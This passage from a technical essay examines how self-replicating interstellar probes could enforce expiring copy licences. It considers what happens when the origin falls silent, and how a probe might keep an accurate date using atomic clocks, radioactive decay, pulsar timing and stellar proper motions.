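A grace period gives a thief the same extra time as it gives honest probes. If a probe accepts a 50-year licence for another 50 years, the exposure window is 100 years, and the population can grow fourfold during it. The origin might as well write the longer term into the licence, where everybody can see it. There is a better case for letting a probe finish a copy it has already started. If each probe builds one copy at a time, a thief could abuse this allowance to get at most one extra copy from each probe at the end of a period.

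Copying at a reduced rate after a missed renewal is probably the worst rule, though it is the most tempting. With a doubling time of 500 years instead of 50, the population grows little in the first few centuries. But the growth never stops, and after 6,000 years it matches 600 years of full-speed copying. The origin could stop it only by sending an order, which a jammer can block, and expiry was meant to remove this dependence on a message.

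### If the origin never speaks again

The rules are hardest to choose when the silence is permanent. On one view, copying should then end, because once the origin that permitted it is gone, nobody can withdraw the permission, correct a fault in the design or answer to whoever lives near the probes. Barlow's colonies follow this rule and stop building probes if Earth stays silent for long enough. A probe also can't tell a dead origin from a jammed one, so if copying can restart after a long enough silence, anyone able to jam the origin for that long can restart it.

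On the other view, probes should be able to continue after their home transmitter is lost. People might launch them partly so that something of their civilization survives a disaster at home. Strict expiry would defeat that purpose, because if a war destroyed the origin, healthy probes 300 light-years away would also die out some centuries later.

The disagreement is about whether a stop can be undone. The usual reason to fail closed is that a probe stopped by mistake can start again, but nobody can take back several thousand copies. This holds only while someone can sign a new licence. If the only signer is dead, stopping is just as permanent, and no probes will remain once the last one wears out.

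But a population of probes can survive without growing. A lapsed probe could be allowed to build one replacement for itself when it is close to failing, hand over its number and shut down. The population could then shrink but not grow, however long the silence lasted, and a jammer or thief could not use the rule to multiply probes. The rule fails if the parent builds its replacement and keeps running, because one probe has then become two. Before the replacement started work, its verifier would therefore need proof that the parent had shut down.

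The origin can also decide this while it still exists, by signing replacement licences for the next 10,000 years and then destroying the keys. The probes would then not have to guess what a dead civilization wanted. The origin's descendants 2,000 years after launch might prefer the probes to end. They could revoke the licences, and if a jammer blocked the revocation, the worst result would be a population of probes that did not shrink.

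For the probes to keep spreading after the origin has gone, they need a successor, a nearby authority whose root key they would accept after, say, 1,000 years without a valid message from the origin. A thief who stole the successor's key would have to jam the origin's messages for 1,000 years before the probes accepted the key. Requiring signatures from several stations, as Petrie suggests for chip regulators, would make the theft harder, but the succession would fail if any of them did not survive the 1,000 years.

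## How well can a probe keep the date by itself?

Period keys, overlapping renewals and the rules for a lapsed probe all require the probe's date to be accurate to within about a year after a 3,000-year flight. Even if both run perfectly, a clock on the probe and a clock at home can end up decades apart, so the makers first have to decide which clock a licence's dates refer to.

### Whose calendar counts

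A moving clock runs slow compared with the clocks it left behind. Krugman (2010), in *Theory of Interstellar Trade*, a half-joking economics paper, gives the standard formula. If a journey takes t years by the origin's clocks, a clock on board counts

t √(1 − v²/c²)

years, where v is the speed of the probe and c the speed of light. For a trip of 300 light-years:

| Speed | Years at the origin | Years counted on board | Gap |
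|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 3,000 | 2,985 | 15 |
| 0.5c | 600 | 520 | 80 |
| 0.9c | 333 | 145 | 188 |

Krugman asked which clocks a merchant should use to calculate the interest on cargo in transit. According to Wei (2013), *Economics of interstellar trade*, the answer is the clocks on the planets. The money could have earned interest in a bond at home, and that interest does not depend on the ship's clock.

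Licences need the same rule. A period key has to expire on the same date for every probe, whatever its speed. If the key ran on onboard time, a probe cruising at 0.9c would accept a stolen 50-year key for 115 years of the origin's calendar. Uncorrected clocks are dangerous because they run slow, so probes keep accepting keys that should have expired. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, the clock is 15 years slow on arrival, which stretches a 50-year exposure window to 65 years. Copies that fly on to other stars inherit this error and add their own.

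The correction is easy if the probe records its speed. At 0.1c, a 3% error in the speed changes the result by about a year. A smaller complication is that neighbouring stars drift past one another at tens of kilometres a second, whereas Krugman assumed that the trading planets do not move relative to each other. At 30 kilometres a second and 300 light-years, the origin and the probes would differ by 11 days on which events at the other end are happening "now". The makers can settle this by programming the verifier to use the origin's version.

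### How steady the clock must be

A clock produces a regular tick and counts the ticks since some starting point. The tick is the easier part.

An ordinary quartz watch gains or loses about half a second a day. A probe's clock that was always wrong by that amount would be six days out after 3,000 years. But quartz crystals age, and their rate changes. If the rate drifts steadily by a fraction D each year, the error after T years is

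D T² / 2

With a drift of one part in a million per year, the clock would be off by 4.5 years on arrival. To stay within one year, the drift must be below about two parts in ten million per year. Good crystals can drift less than that, but nobody has measured one over centuries.

An atomic clock corrects a quartz oscillator by checking it against the frequency of radiation that a particular kind of atom absorbs. Navigation satellites carry atomic clocks but still need corrections from the ground, twice a day for GPS, because navigation depends on billionths of a second. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built the Deep Space Atomic Clock to work without most of these corrections. According to *Working overtime* (2021), it is about the size of a toaster and keeps time with mercury ions. It went into Earth orbit in June 2019 and ran until September 2021.

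JPL's *Deep Space Atomic Clock (DSAC)* (2022) gives the clock's drift as 3 parts in 10¹⁶ per day. *Physics*, the American Physical Society's magazine, put the resulting error at one nanosecond over eight days. At that drift rate, the clock would be off by about 16 seconds after 3,000 years, which is about two million times more accurate than a probe needs.

That extrapolates a long way from short tests. Physics Today's *Keeping time in space* (2021) reported on nine months of testing and a continuous run of 23 days. *Pulsars as Natural Oscillators for Long-Term Deep-Space Missions* (2026) notes that the published figures cover averaging times of at most 50 days, and that nobody has studied how the clock behaves over years or decades. Still, a drift a thousand times worse than the measured one would put the probe's clock off by less than five hours.

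A probe can also recover the length of a tick if it is lost, because atoms of one kind are the same everywhere. The engraved cover of the record on NASA's Voyager spacecraft relies on this to give the record's playing speed. It uses units of 0.70 billionths of a second, a time set by the hydrogen atom, so that a finder who doesn't know what a second is could work out the speed. A probe that builds a new atomic clock therefore gets the right rate without any reference from home, but it can't use the new clock to recover the number of ticks since launch.

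### Clocks that stop, overflow and restart

Physics Today gave the Deep Space Atomic Clock a predicted life of three to five years. JPL later gave a figure of more than seven years. JPL's main concerns are the fading ultraviolet lamp and the dwindling supplies of neon and mercury vapour. If each clock lasted seven years, a probe would go through about 430 of them on the way to a star 300 light-years away.

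Atomic clocks fail in service. ISRO's *IRNSS-1F successfully completed its mission life of 10 years* (2026) records that the atomic clock on an Indian navigation satellite stopped on 13 March 2026, three days after the satellite reached the end of its design life. That left three working satellites in a system that needs at least four. IANS's *Dr Jitendra Singh lauds ISRO operationalising NVS-03; NavIC regains position* (2026) reported that full service returned on 3 December, after India had launched a replacement. The Space Review's *NavIC* (2026) counts six full or partial failures among the system's eleven satellites and attributes many of them to faulty atomic clocks. The Long Now Foundation is building a clock meant to run for 10,000 years. In *Scientists vs. Pulsars*, written for the foundation, Brown (2010) says that people hear that an atomic clock loses a second in billions of years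 and imagine that the clock will last that long, when in fact it needs a large technical establishment to keep it going.

A self-replicating probe can presumably build new clocks, since it can build a copy of itself. It must carry the count over from each clock to its replacement, which it can do by running the two side by side for a while. It can also keep several clocks of different ages so that no single failure stops them all.

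The count can also fail while the hardware is sound. NASA lost its comet probe Deep Impact in August 2013, eight years after launch, although its main mission had taken less than six months. Clark (2013), in *NASA declares end to Deep Impact comet mission*, quotes chief scientist Michael A'Hearn, who blamed an overflow in the onboard time that made the computer restart over and over. A'Hearn told National Geographic (2013) that the software would have misread any date after 11 August 2013. That date fits a 32-bit counter of tenths of a second starting at the beginning of 2000, which would fill up after 13.6 years. JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Comet Hunter Mission Comes to an End*, however, says that the exact cause is unknown and mentions only a potential time problem.

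This kind of failure is easy to avoid, since another 32 bits would have let the counter run for about 58 billion years. The danger is that designers overlook the problem, or that some minor program keeps its own shorter count.

Restarting is harder. NASA's Opportunity rover fell silent on Mars in June 2018, when a dust storm cut off its sunlight. JPL's *Six Things About Opportunity's Recovery Efforts* (2018) explained what would happen if its clock had lost track of time. The rover could make assumptions about the time from clues such as an increase in sunlight, and engineers would reset the clock once they were in contact again. (Opportunity never answered.)

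A probe can use sunlight to tell the time of day, but not the century. If it loses power, it can restart its clock from the last date it saved, but the clock will be slow by however long the power was off. After an 80-year outage, the probe would accept a stolen key that expired decades ago. It needs some record of time that builds up without power.

### Radioactive decay as a clock

Every atom of a radioactive isotope has the same fixed chance of decaying in a given year, whether or not the machine around it is running. If a sealed sample started with N₀ atoms and N are left, its age is

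t = τ ln(N₀/N)

where τ is the average life of an atom, equal to the half-life divided by 0.693. The number of decays per second is proportional to the number of atoms left, so a detector can compare the rate now with the rate at the start. Decays happen at random, and a count of n typically misses the true average by √n. The resulting error in the date is about

τ / √n

Americium-241, the isotope in many smoke detectors, suits the running example. Its half-life is about 432 years, so τ is 623 years, and a million counts determine the date to within about 0.6 years. One microgram would be plenty for the flight, even as it decays. The last column assumes that the detector records every decay.

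| Age of the sample | Decays per second | Time to collect a million counts |
|---|---|---|
| New | 127,000 | 8 seconds |
| 3,000 years | 1,030 | 16 minutes |
| 10,000 years | 0.014 | 2.3 years |

For a long time, therefore, other errors matter more than randomness. If the detector loses a tenth of a percent of its sensitivity, the date shifts by 0.6 years. Physicists know the half-life of americium-241 only to about one part in a thousand, which alone causes an error of three or four years after 3,000 years. The origin could measure the half-life more precisely before launch, or do so afterwards and radio the new figure to the probe. The sample travels with the probe, so it measures onboard time and needs the same 15-year correction as any other clock on board.

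Comparing the americium with its decay product avoids the problem of the ageing detector. Americium-241 decays into neptunium-237, which lasts for millions of years. If the sample was pure at the start and nothing has leaked, the ratio of the two gives its age, whatever the sample's original size. The proportion of americium falls by 0.16% a year, which a good instrument can easily measure.

The Voyager record cover carries a clock of this type. NASA's *The Golden Record Cover* describes a spot of very pure uranium-238, with an activity of 0.00026 microcuries, plated onto it. A finder could compare the remaining uranium with its decay products to calculate how long ago the spacecraft was launched.

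Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.51 billion years, so it decays far too slowly for a probe to keep the date with it. The spot of uranium plated on Voyager produces about ten decays a second. A finder could count a million decays in 29 hours, but the date would be uncertain by 6.5 million years. Counting every decay for a century would still leave an error of 37,000 years. Counting atoms is better in principle, but only 15 in every billion uranium atoms decay in a century, and an impurity of one part in a million in the original plating would look like 6,500 years of age. These errors are small enough for a finder who wants to know whether Voyager is a million or a billion years old.

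### The date a copy inherits

A newly built replicator has no past of its own, and its clock starts at whatever date its parent gives it, a problem no existing spacecraft has.

Rounding errors are harmless. A parent can easily set the copy's clock to within a second, so a hundred generations would add less than two minutes. But a copy and all its descendants also inherit any gross error. One of the Foresight principles that Freitas and Merkle reproduce is that any replicated information should be error free. A checksum or signature made before launch can enforce this for the blueprint, which is the same in every copy. The date is different for each copy, so nothing signed in advance can verify it.

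A new craft can start with the wrong time by accident, as Boeing's Starliner capsule did on its first test flight in December 2019. NASA found that a coding error made it copy the time from its carrier rocket before the last part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time for launch. The capsule's timer was 11 hours off, according to SpaceNews. It fired its thrusters for the wrong phase of the mission, and by the time controllers took over, it had too little propellant left to dock with the space station. Starliner had controllers within reach, but a new probe that got a wrong date from its parent could run on it for centuries.

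Wrong dates can also spread better than right ones. Suppose a thief keeps broadcasting forged licences after the stolen key expires in 3050. Probes with the right date refuse them, but a probe whose clock stopped in 3040 keeps accepting them, and so do its copies, which inherit the stopped clock. After 600 years that probe could have about 4,100 descendants. The 50-year limit on a stolen key would then hold for every family of probes except this one, the only one still growing.

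The parent could hand over a physical clock along with the number. If it gave each copy half of its americium, including the neptunium mixed in, the copy could work out the date from the ratio of the two elements, and the parent would have to separate them chemically to falsify it. But the sample shrinks with every generation. If the first probe at the destination had a gram and the population doubled every 50 years, each probe would hold a fifth of a microgram of americium after 1,000 years. After 2,000 years, each sample would produce only one decay every three and a half minutes, and a million counts would take nearly seven years. A copy would do better to check the date against a source independent of both itself and its parent before it is allowed to build anything.

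### Expiry by physical decay

Radioactive decay could also provide a cruder safeguard. If a probe needed a radioactive material to copy itself and could not find or make more, copying would end when the material ran out, regardless of what any clock showed.

The Foresight rules already suggest making replicators depend on "vitamins" that do not exist in nature, an approach Jacobstein calls the vitamin architecture. Ellery and Eiben's proposed kill switch rations metals that never decay, so it works only while somebody controls the depot. A vitamin with a half-life would have an end date that no message could extend.

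The closest real proposal concerned nuclear weapons. Many warheads use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to boost their explosive force, and The Washington Post reported in 1989 that it decays at about 5.5% a year. Without fresh supplies, half of it is gone in about twelve years and 94% in fifty. The United States had just closed its tritium reactors for safety reasons. A 1988 proposal in *Science* was for both superpowers to stop producing tritium and let its decay set the pace of disarmament. *The Tritium Factor*, from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, describes a workshop on whether that was feasible. Some argued that running out of tritium would weaken the American deterrent, and others saw an opportunity for a formal treaty. Cochran, Paine and Norris (1991), at the Natural Resources Defense Council, projected how the stockpile would shrink without further production.

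The superpowers never adopted the plan. They cut their arsenals by treaty and unilateral decision instead, and the United States refilled its remaining warheads with tritium from those it retired. In 2003 it began producing tritium again in a civilian power reactor. Decay sets a deadline only if the holder cannot make more of the isotope, which is a serious weakness when the holder is a machine designed to manufacture things. Americium-241 does not occur in useful amounts in nature, but a probe with a nuclear reactor and the right starting material could produce it.

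The material must also do something essential to copying. A warhead needs the tritium itself, and no software change can make up for missing gas. If a probe's americium only fed a detector that signaled when enough was left, a thief could replace the detector.

Suppose these problems were solved, and each probe needed at least one microgram of americium-241 to copy. A gram at launch would then put a ceiling on the whole population:

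| Years after launch | Most probes that one gram can support |
|---|---|
| 3,000 (arrival) | 8,100 |
| 3,610 | 3,000 |
| 6,000 | 66 |
| 8,600 | 1 |

In the worst case of the running example, a revocation would arrive in the year 3610, and by then a stolen key could have turned one probe into 4,700. The ceiling would reduce that only to 3,000. Sending ten milligrams instead of a gram would cut these counts a hundredfold, so the origin controls the number of probes mainly through how much it ships.

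Physical decay gives much less control over the timing. The isotope decays as fast in flight as it does after arrival, so anything that survives a 3,000-year flight in quantity will not run out soon afterwards. With a half-life of 50 years, to match the period keys, a gram of some similarly heavy isotope would arrive as about 2,000 atoms. Decay can therefore cap the population and end it after several thousand years, but it can't replace a 50-year key. It also limits the origin as much as the thief, since a fresh supply would take another 3,000 years to arrive.

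## Could pulsars tell a probe the date?

A probe that has lost power, or a copy that cannot trust the date it inherited, needs an outside source of time, and pulsars are the obvious candidates. A pulsar is a neutron star, the collapsed core of a star that exploded, and it sends out beams of radio waves and X-rays as it spins. An observer in the path of a beam receives a pulse on every turn. The fastest pulsars spin hundreds of times a second, and they keep spinning while the probe's power is off.

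### How astronomers time a pulsar

A pulsar slows down as it loses energy. Astronomers describe its spin by the phase φ, the number of turns it has made, including fractions:

φ(t) = φ₀ + f (t − t₀) + ½ f′ (t − t₀)² + ⅙ f″ (t − t₀)³

Here φ₀ is the phase on a reference date t₀, f is the number of turns per second on that date, f′ is the rate at which f changes (a negative number), and f″ is the rate at which f′ changes.

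A single pulse is usually too faint to measure, so astronomers cut the signal into pieces one period long and add many of them together. They slide the result along a standard template until the two match, which gives the arrival time. *Autonomous Spacecraft Navigation With Pulsars* (2013) shows how a spacecraft would convert the difference between measured and predicted phase into a distance along the line to the pulsar. A clock error shifts the phase in the same way as a position error.

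The steadiest pulsars are millisecond pulsars, which spin once every few thousandths of a second. *Pulsars as Natural Oscillators for Long-Term Deep-Space Missions* examined 68 of them, using 15 years of data from NANOGrav, a North American project that times pulsars with radio telescopes to look for gravitational waves. It averaged 11 of them, giving more weight to the steadier ones. Over ten years or more, the average was stable to about 6 parts in 10¹⁶, or a fifth of a microsecond in a decade. A probe that had to predict the pulses in advance would do worse, because the study fitted its pulsar models to all 15 years at once and chose pulsars with few recorded glitches (sudden jumps in spin).

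Hobbs, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *A pulsar-based time-scale from the International Pulsar Timing Array*, built a time scale from 48 pulsars by two independent methods. Both results agreed with the best atomic time scale to within the errors. The pulsar time scale depended almost entirely on a few pulsars, since dropping 22 of the 48 changed it by at most 13 billionths of a second.

A probe could use a pulsar time scale to detect an irregular clock, but not one set to the wrong year. Hobbs explains in *Development of a Pulsar-Based Timescale* that nobody knows a pulsar's true spin rate or slowdown beforehand, so astronomers estimate both from pulse arrival times measured with their own clocks. If a clock runs steadily fast, or drifts steadily, the error ends up in their estimates for the pulsar.

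### Are laboratory clocks better?

Hartnett and Luiten (2010), in *A Comparison of Astrophysical and Terrestrial Frequency Standards*, disputed the popular claim that pulsars are the best clocks in the universe. They put the best laboratory clocks at a few parts in 10¹⁷, against about one part in 10¹⁵ for the best pulsars over ten years. They concluded that pulsars could overtake laboratory clocks only over hundreds of years, if at all. The direct comparisons covered only two years, and beyond that the argument depends on how thoroughly physicists have checked atomic clocks for errors. Hobbs and colleagues also doubted that pulsars would improve the best time scales within a decade. They added that no individual atomic clock was likely to run for the 15 or so years over which pulsars might match atomic clocks.

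This dispute hardly affects a probe, which can tolerate an error of a year in 3,000. Either kind of clock is billions of times better than that. But somebody has to keep an atomic clock running, and a pulsar's pulses all look alike, so a probe can't tell the date from a single pulse.

### Timing pulsars from a spacecraft

*Pulsar Timing and its Application for Navigation and Gravitational Wave Detection* (2017) describes an early estimate by Downs that a spacecraft observing 27 radio pulsars for 24 hours could find its position to within about 1,500 km. Because detecting radio pulsars takes large antennas, later designs use X-rays, which small detectors can pick up.

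NASA tested the idea with SEXTANT, an experiment that used NICER, an X-ray telescope on the International Space Station. StarDate, an astronomy programme, reports that SEXTANT found the station's position to within three miles. All the X-ray tests so far have been in Earth orbit, where ground tracking and the known pull of gravity make the problem easier than in deep space.

In *New Timing Results of MSPs from NICER Observations*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) timed six millisecond pulsars using six years of data from the NICER telescope. The best, B1937+21, turns 642 times a second, but NICER caught only about one photon for every 2,000 turns, and some of those came from the background, so measuring each pulse arrival time took up to 30 days of data. The two best pulsars were stable to about one part in 10¹⁴ over 1,000 days. For three pulsars, including B1937+21, the X-ray results were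 about as good as those from radio telescopes.

### Counting turns without a break

One way to use a pulsar is to count its turns from launch onwards. The count depends on where the probe is as well as on the date. A pulse that reaches the origin at time t reaches the probe at about

t − d/c

where d is how much closer the probe is to the pulsar. A probe that flew 300 light-years straight towards a pulsar would count 300 years' worth of extra turns on the way. The probe has four unknowns, the date and three coordinates of its position, so it needs to count at least four pulsars in different directions.

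The probe can recover from short gaps in its count if it can work out how many turns it missed. B1937+21 turns 20 billion times a year, and to tell one turn from the next, the probe must know its position to within half the distance that light travels during one turn. *Interplanetary spacecraft navigation using pulsars* (2013) gives this limit as about 225 km for a period of 1.5 milliseconds. An error of one metre per second in the probe's speed would put its position off by more than that in less than three days, so a long power failure would end the count.

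*A Norm-Minimization Algorithm for Solving the Cold-Start Problem with XNAV* (Hou and Putnam, 2023) describes how a lost spacecraft could find its position by observing several pulsars and searching for the one place where all their phases fit. In simulations with eight or nine pulsars, the method picked out a single position in a flat region extending 10 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun), with a typical error of about 15 km. But the simulated spacecraft still knew the date. Its clock had gone uncorrected for only 60 days, and the clock's remaining error was ten microseconds. The computation also grows with the cube of the region's size, so widening the search from 10 astronomical units to a light-year would multiply the work by about 250 billion.

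### The maps on Pioneer and Voyager

A probe could also estimate the date by measuring how much a pulsar has slowed, which requires no count. Four spacecraft already carry the information needed. Frank Drake designed a map of 14 pulsars that NASA engraved on the plaques of Pioneer 10 and 11 and later on the covers of the Voyager records. National Geographic's *NASA sent a map to space to help aliens find Earth* says that the map points back to Earth "both in space and in time". Lines on the map show the direction of each pulsar, and binary numbers give its period as a multiple of a time unit based on hydrogen. According to Caltech's magazine, finders could work out how long ago the message was sent by comparing the engraved periods with the current ones.

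For example, the map gives the Crab pulsar's period as 33.1296 milliseconds. A catalogue entry for April 2001 gives 33.5223 milliseconds, increasing by 13.27 microseconds a year. At that rate, the difference of 392.7 microseconds took 29.6 years to build up, which dates the map to late 1971, shortly before Pioneer 10 launched in March 1972.

Johnston (2007) did the same for all 14 pulsars. Thirteen of the dates averaged 1969.7, give or take 1.2 years, and the other was about 1400 BC. OEIS's *Pulsar periods from the Pioneer/Voyager plaques (1972)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, notes that Johnston's table lists this date beside the wrong pulsar. It belongs to B1240−64, whose period the map gives as exactly 0.388 seconds. Astronomers had evidently measured the period to only three figures, and the rounding made the date more than 3,000 years too early.

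The Voyagers left in 1977 with the same numbers, so the map would make them look about six years older than they are. (Voyager's uranium sample gives a separate and much coarser date.)

### Why the steadiest pulsars make the worst calendars

Johnston had an advantage that a probe would not have, because astronomers had corrected both sets of periods for the Earth's motion. A probe moving away from a pulsar receives the pulses more slowly (the Doppler effect), so the pulsar looks older than it is. A measured spin rate depends on both speed and date:

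(measured rate ÷ rate in the model) − 1 ≈ u/c − sT

Here u is the probe's speed towards the pulsar, T is the number of years since the model's date, and s is the fraction by which the pulsar slows each year.

*45 Years of Rotation of the Crab Pulsar* (Lyne, Jordan and colleagues, 2014) gives the Crab's rotation rate as 29.947 turns per second, falling by 3.775 × 10⁻¹⁰ each second. Over a year it loses 0.0119 turns per second, so s, the fraction lost per year, is 0.04%. Multiplying s by the speed of light gives 119 km/s. To a probe moving away at that speed, the Crab would appear one year older than it is. B1937+21 slows by only two parts in a billion each year, so a speed of just 0.64 metres per second would cause the same one-year error.

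The table does the same for other pulsars, using the rates in Zheng and colleagues' paper and the catalogue values Johnston lists. The last column shows the error in the date if the probe is moving toward or away from the pulsar at 30 km/s, about as fast as neighbouring stars drift, and the calculation doesn't correct for that motion.

| Pulsar | Turns per second | One year's slowing, as a speed | Error in the date from an unknown 30 km/s |
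|---|---|---|---|
| Crab | 30 | 119 km/s | 3 months |
| Vela | 11 | 13 km/s | 2.3 years |
| B1929+10 | 4.4 | 48 m/s | 620 years |
| B1821−24 | 327 | 5 m/s | 6,000 years |
| B1937+21 | 642 | 0.64 m/s | 47,000 years |
| J0437−4715 | 174 | 0.09 m/s | 320,000 years |

Millisecond pulsars keep good time because their spin hardly slows, but this also means a probe could learn almost nothing about the date from their spin rate. The Crab pulsar is young and slows quickly, so it keeps time poorly, but its spin rate is a good indicator of the date.

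### Solving for speed and date together

One pulsar gives one equation with two unknowns, u and T. Velocity has three components, so a probe needs four pulsars in different directions to find its velocity and the date together. The best set is three millisecond pulsars and the Crab. The millisecond pulsars measure velocity, since any change in their apparent rate is almost certainly due to motion.

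Suppose a probe loses power for 80 years and restarts with its speed unknown. The spin of the pulsar B1937+21 slows so little in that time that ignoring the change would put the probe's velocity estimate off by only about 50 metres per second. The Crab pulsar's spin slows by 3% over the same 80 years, so the probe can work out the date from it. An error of 50 metres per second in velocity would shift that date by only four hours.

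A probe in flight needs the speedometers more than a probe that has settled near a star does. At a tenth of the speed of light, a 3% error in the speed is 900 km/s, which would put the date the probe calculates from the Crab pulsar off by seven and a half years.

The measurement is easy. If the probe can time the Crab's pulses to a hundredth of a turn, it can measure the pulse rate to one part in a million in about six minutes. The pulsar slows by more than that in a day. A newly built atomic clock would be accurate enough for the timing. An optical telescope might be enough, since some of the early measurements that Lyne and colleagues used were optical.

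### An error of a light-year is an error of a year

The Crab's spin shows how old the star was when the light left it. To get the origin's date from that age, the probe must correct for its own position, as it does when counting turns. A probe 300 light-years closer to the Crab than the origin is sees the star 300 years older than the origin does. Each light-year of error in the probe's position along the line to the pulsar shifts the date by one year.

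A probe that has reached the right star has a fairly good estimate of its position. If it ignored the star's drift of 30 km/s, the estimate would be off by at most 0.3 light-years after 3,000 years.

The distance to the pulsar is a bigger problem. Pulses spread out in spheres, so they arrive later at a place off to one side than a flat wave would. For a sideways distance r and a pulsar at distance D, the delay is about

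r² / (2cD)

Hou and Putnam found that their method failed without this correction even inside the solar system. Johnston lists two distances for the Crab, equivalent to 6,500 and 8,100 light-years, which give corrections of 6.9 and 5.5 years for a probe 300 light-years to one side. The uncertainty in the distance alone shifts the date by 1.4 years, more than the one-year error that 50-year keys can tolerate.

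The probe can avoid this problem by measuring the Crab pulsar on arrival, while its clock still works, and saving the result. After a power failure, it measures the pulsar again from the same place and compares the two results, so neither distance matters.

### How far ahead can anyone predict the Crab?

Everything so far assumes that the probe knows how the Crab's slowdown will continue. Astronomers describe it by a power law, f′ = −κ fⁿ, where κ is a constant and n is the braking index. In the simplest theory, a spinning magnet losing energy as radiation, n is 3. For a pulsar that follows the law, the time since it turned at the rate f₀ is

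T = τ/(n − 1) × [(f₀/f)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1]

where τ is f₀ divided by the size of f₀′, about 2,500 years for the Crab.

Lyne and colleagues found that n was close to 2.5 between glitches but 2.342 over the whole 45 years, during which they recorded 24 glitches. The jumps themselves would do no harm to a probe's date. The largest, in March 2004, sped the star up by less than it slows in five hours, and most of a jump usually disappears within about 20 days. But many glitches also leave the star slowing slightly faster for good, and these small changes account for the difference between the two values of n. The glitches are unevenly spaced too. Fifteen of the 24 fell within eleven years, and only about 0.5% of random simulations showed as much clustering.

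The table shows what happens if the true value of n is 2.5 and the probe uses 2.342.

| True time since the last good measurement | Time that the probe calculates | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 79.8 years | 0.2 years |
| 300 years | 297 years | 3 years |
| 1,000 years | 974 years | 26 years |
| 3,000 years | 2,818 years | 182 years |

The probe's date comes out too early, which is the dangerous kind of error. The opposite mistake would make the date about 200 years too late after 3,000 years.

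Real errors could be larger, since the Crab may not follow any power law for that long. *Modelling the braking "index" of isolated pulsars* (2023), which uses data up to August 2022, finds that the average braking index keeps falling towards 2.3 as the record gets longer. *Braking index jumps in young pulsars* (2019) notes that if the same trend continued for a few thousand years, the Crab would become more like a magnetar, a rare type of slowly turning, strongly magnetic neutron star. Checking against other young pulsars would help, but Lyne and colleagues counted only eight pulsars with a reliably measured braking index, and Vela's is uncertain by 0.2.

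Drake, Carl Sagan and Linda Salzman Sagan expected something similar in 1972. In a passage Johnston quotes, they wrote that finders with no record of glitches could still date the launch "to the nearest century or millennium".

### Pulsars that a distant probe cannot see

A pulsar is visible only where its beam sweeps past. Seen from the Crab pulsar, the origin and a probe 300 light-years to one side of it are less than three degrees apart, so the probe will probably see the pulsar too. For a pulsar only 300 light-years from the origin, the angle is 45 degrees, and the beam may miss the probe. The probe would also see pulsars that nobody at the origin has timed, and would have to build its own models of them. *Lost in space?* (2021) warns that if the probe used radio rather than X-rays, thin gas between the stars could spoil the timing at distances of light-years.

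A pulsar's beam can also move. Lyne and colleagues cite evidence that the Crab's magnetic axis is tilting away from its spin axis by about 0.006 degrees a year, although the figure depends on the model of the beam. At that rate it would tilt by 18 degrees in 3,000 years, perhaps enough to take the beam out of a probe's view. A probe could detect the pulses fading and switch to another young pulsar while its clock still worked.

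A newly built copy gets its saved measurements from its parent, as it does its clock, so they can be wrong in the same way. If the parent's clock was 600 years slow when it measured the Crab, the copy's calendar will be 600 years slow too. The origin could instead put its own measurements of the Crab in the signed blueprint, where no parent can alter them. They would be over 3,000 years old and would give the date only to within two or three centuries. That is enough to expose a clock 600 years slow, but not to show which 50-year key is current.

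## Could the positions of the stars tell a probe the date?

Over thousands of years, the paths of ordinary stars are easier to predict than the Crab pulsar's spin. Most stars are too far apart to pull on one another noticeably, and the Galaxy's gravity bends the paths of neighbouring stars almost equally, so over that time they drift past one another in nearly straight lines. The origin could put a star catalogue in the signed blueprint, and every new copy could compare it with the sky.

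### Dating a photograph from its stars

A star's proper motion is the angle by which it shifts across the sky each year, usually given in arcseconds (3,600 to a degree). Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, moves 3.9 arcseconds a year and takes nearly 500 years to cross the width of the full Moon. Most stars move far more slowly.

A catalogue lists each star's position on a reference date and its proper motion. To date a photograph, a computer shifts the catalogue's stars to where they should be in some trial year, measures how badly they match the photograph, and tries other years until it finds the best match. A single star gives the date with an error of

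σ / μ

where σ is the error in its measured position and μ is its proper motion. If the position is good to 0.1 arcseconds and the star moves one arcsecond a year, the date is good to about five weeks. For many stars with independent errors, the combined error is

1 / √(Σ (μᵢ/σᵢ)²)

A hundred similar stars therefore give a date ten times as precise as one star. Fast stars help most, since one that moves an arcsecond a year gives as precise a date as a hundred that move a tenth as fast.

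Barron, Hogg and colleagues (2008), in *Blind Date*, tested the method on 47 photographs of the star cluster M44 that Harvard's observatory had collected between 1910 and 1975. Their program received only the scanned images, with no information about when or how they were taken. For the 27 good photographs, the median error was 1.29 years, and every true date fell within the program's stated uncertainty. For the other 20, which included blurred, cracked and double-exposed plates, the median error was 4.00 years, and 17 of the true dates fell within the stated uncertainty. The search reached the same answer even when it started more than a century from the true year, so a probe with a badly wrong clock could still use the method.

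### The date of Ptolemy's catalogue

Historians have applied the same principle to a much older record, the *Almagest* of the Greek astronomer Ptolemy, which lists about a thousand stars. *The star catalogues of Ptolemaios and Ulugh Beg* (2012) converts the date Ptolemy gave for the list to 20 July 137. Many scholars suspect that he took the positions from Hipparchus, who worked more than two centuries earlier, and merely adjusted them for the slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis.

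In 2000 Dambis and Efremov used proper motions to date the catalogue to about 89 BC, give or take 112 years, which favours Hipparchus. Baiget Orts (2026) reports two objections in *Speed-Error Cross-Correlation Dating of Ancient Star Catalogues, with Application to the Almagest*. Duke found that the pattern behind the result was not statistically significant, and Nickiforov found that the method gave the wrong date for the catalogue of Ulugh Beg, which astronomers in Samarkand compiled in about 1437.

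Using a new method, Baiget Orts gets 49 BC from the stars' latitudes and 165 BC from their longitudes. When he repeated each calculation on a thousand random resamplings of the stars, 74% of the dates came out BC. He concludes that the positions are not Ptolemy's own. That conclusion is too strong, because the middle 68% of the longitude results run from 384 BC to AD 176, a range that includes Ptolemy's date.

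The errors in these catalogues are large. Ptolemy's latitudes are typically off by about 23 arcminutes (1,380 arcseconds). Arcturus, which most influences the latitude result, moves 2.3 arcseconds a year in latitude, so on its own it would date the catalogue only to within 600 years.

A worse problem for a probe is an error that its software does not expect. The latitude method dated Ulugh Beg's catalogue to 1177, with a range of 1126 to 1182, so it missed the true date by 260 years while appearing accurate to a few decades. Baiget Orts attributes this miss to errors that vary smoothly across the sky, which averaging over more stars does not remove. A probe's camera could have similar errors.

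### Position and date from two photographs

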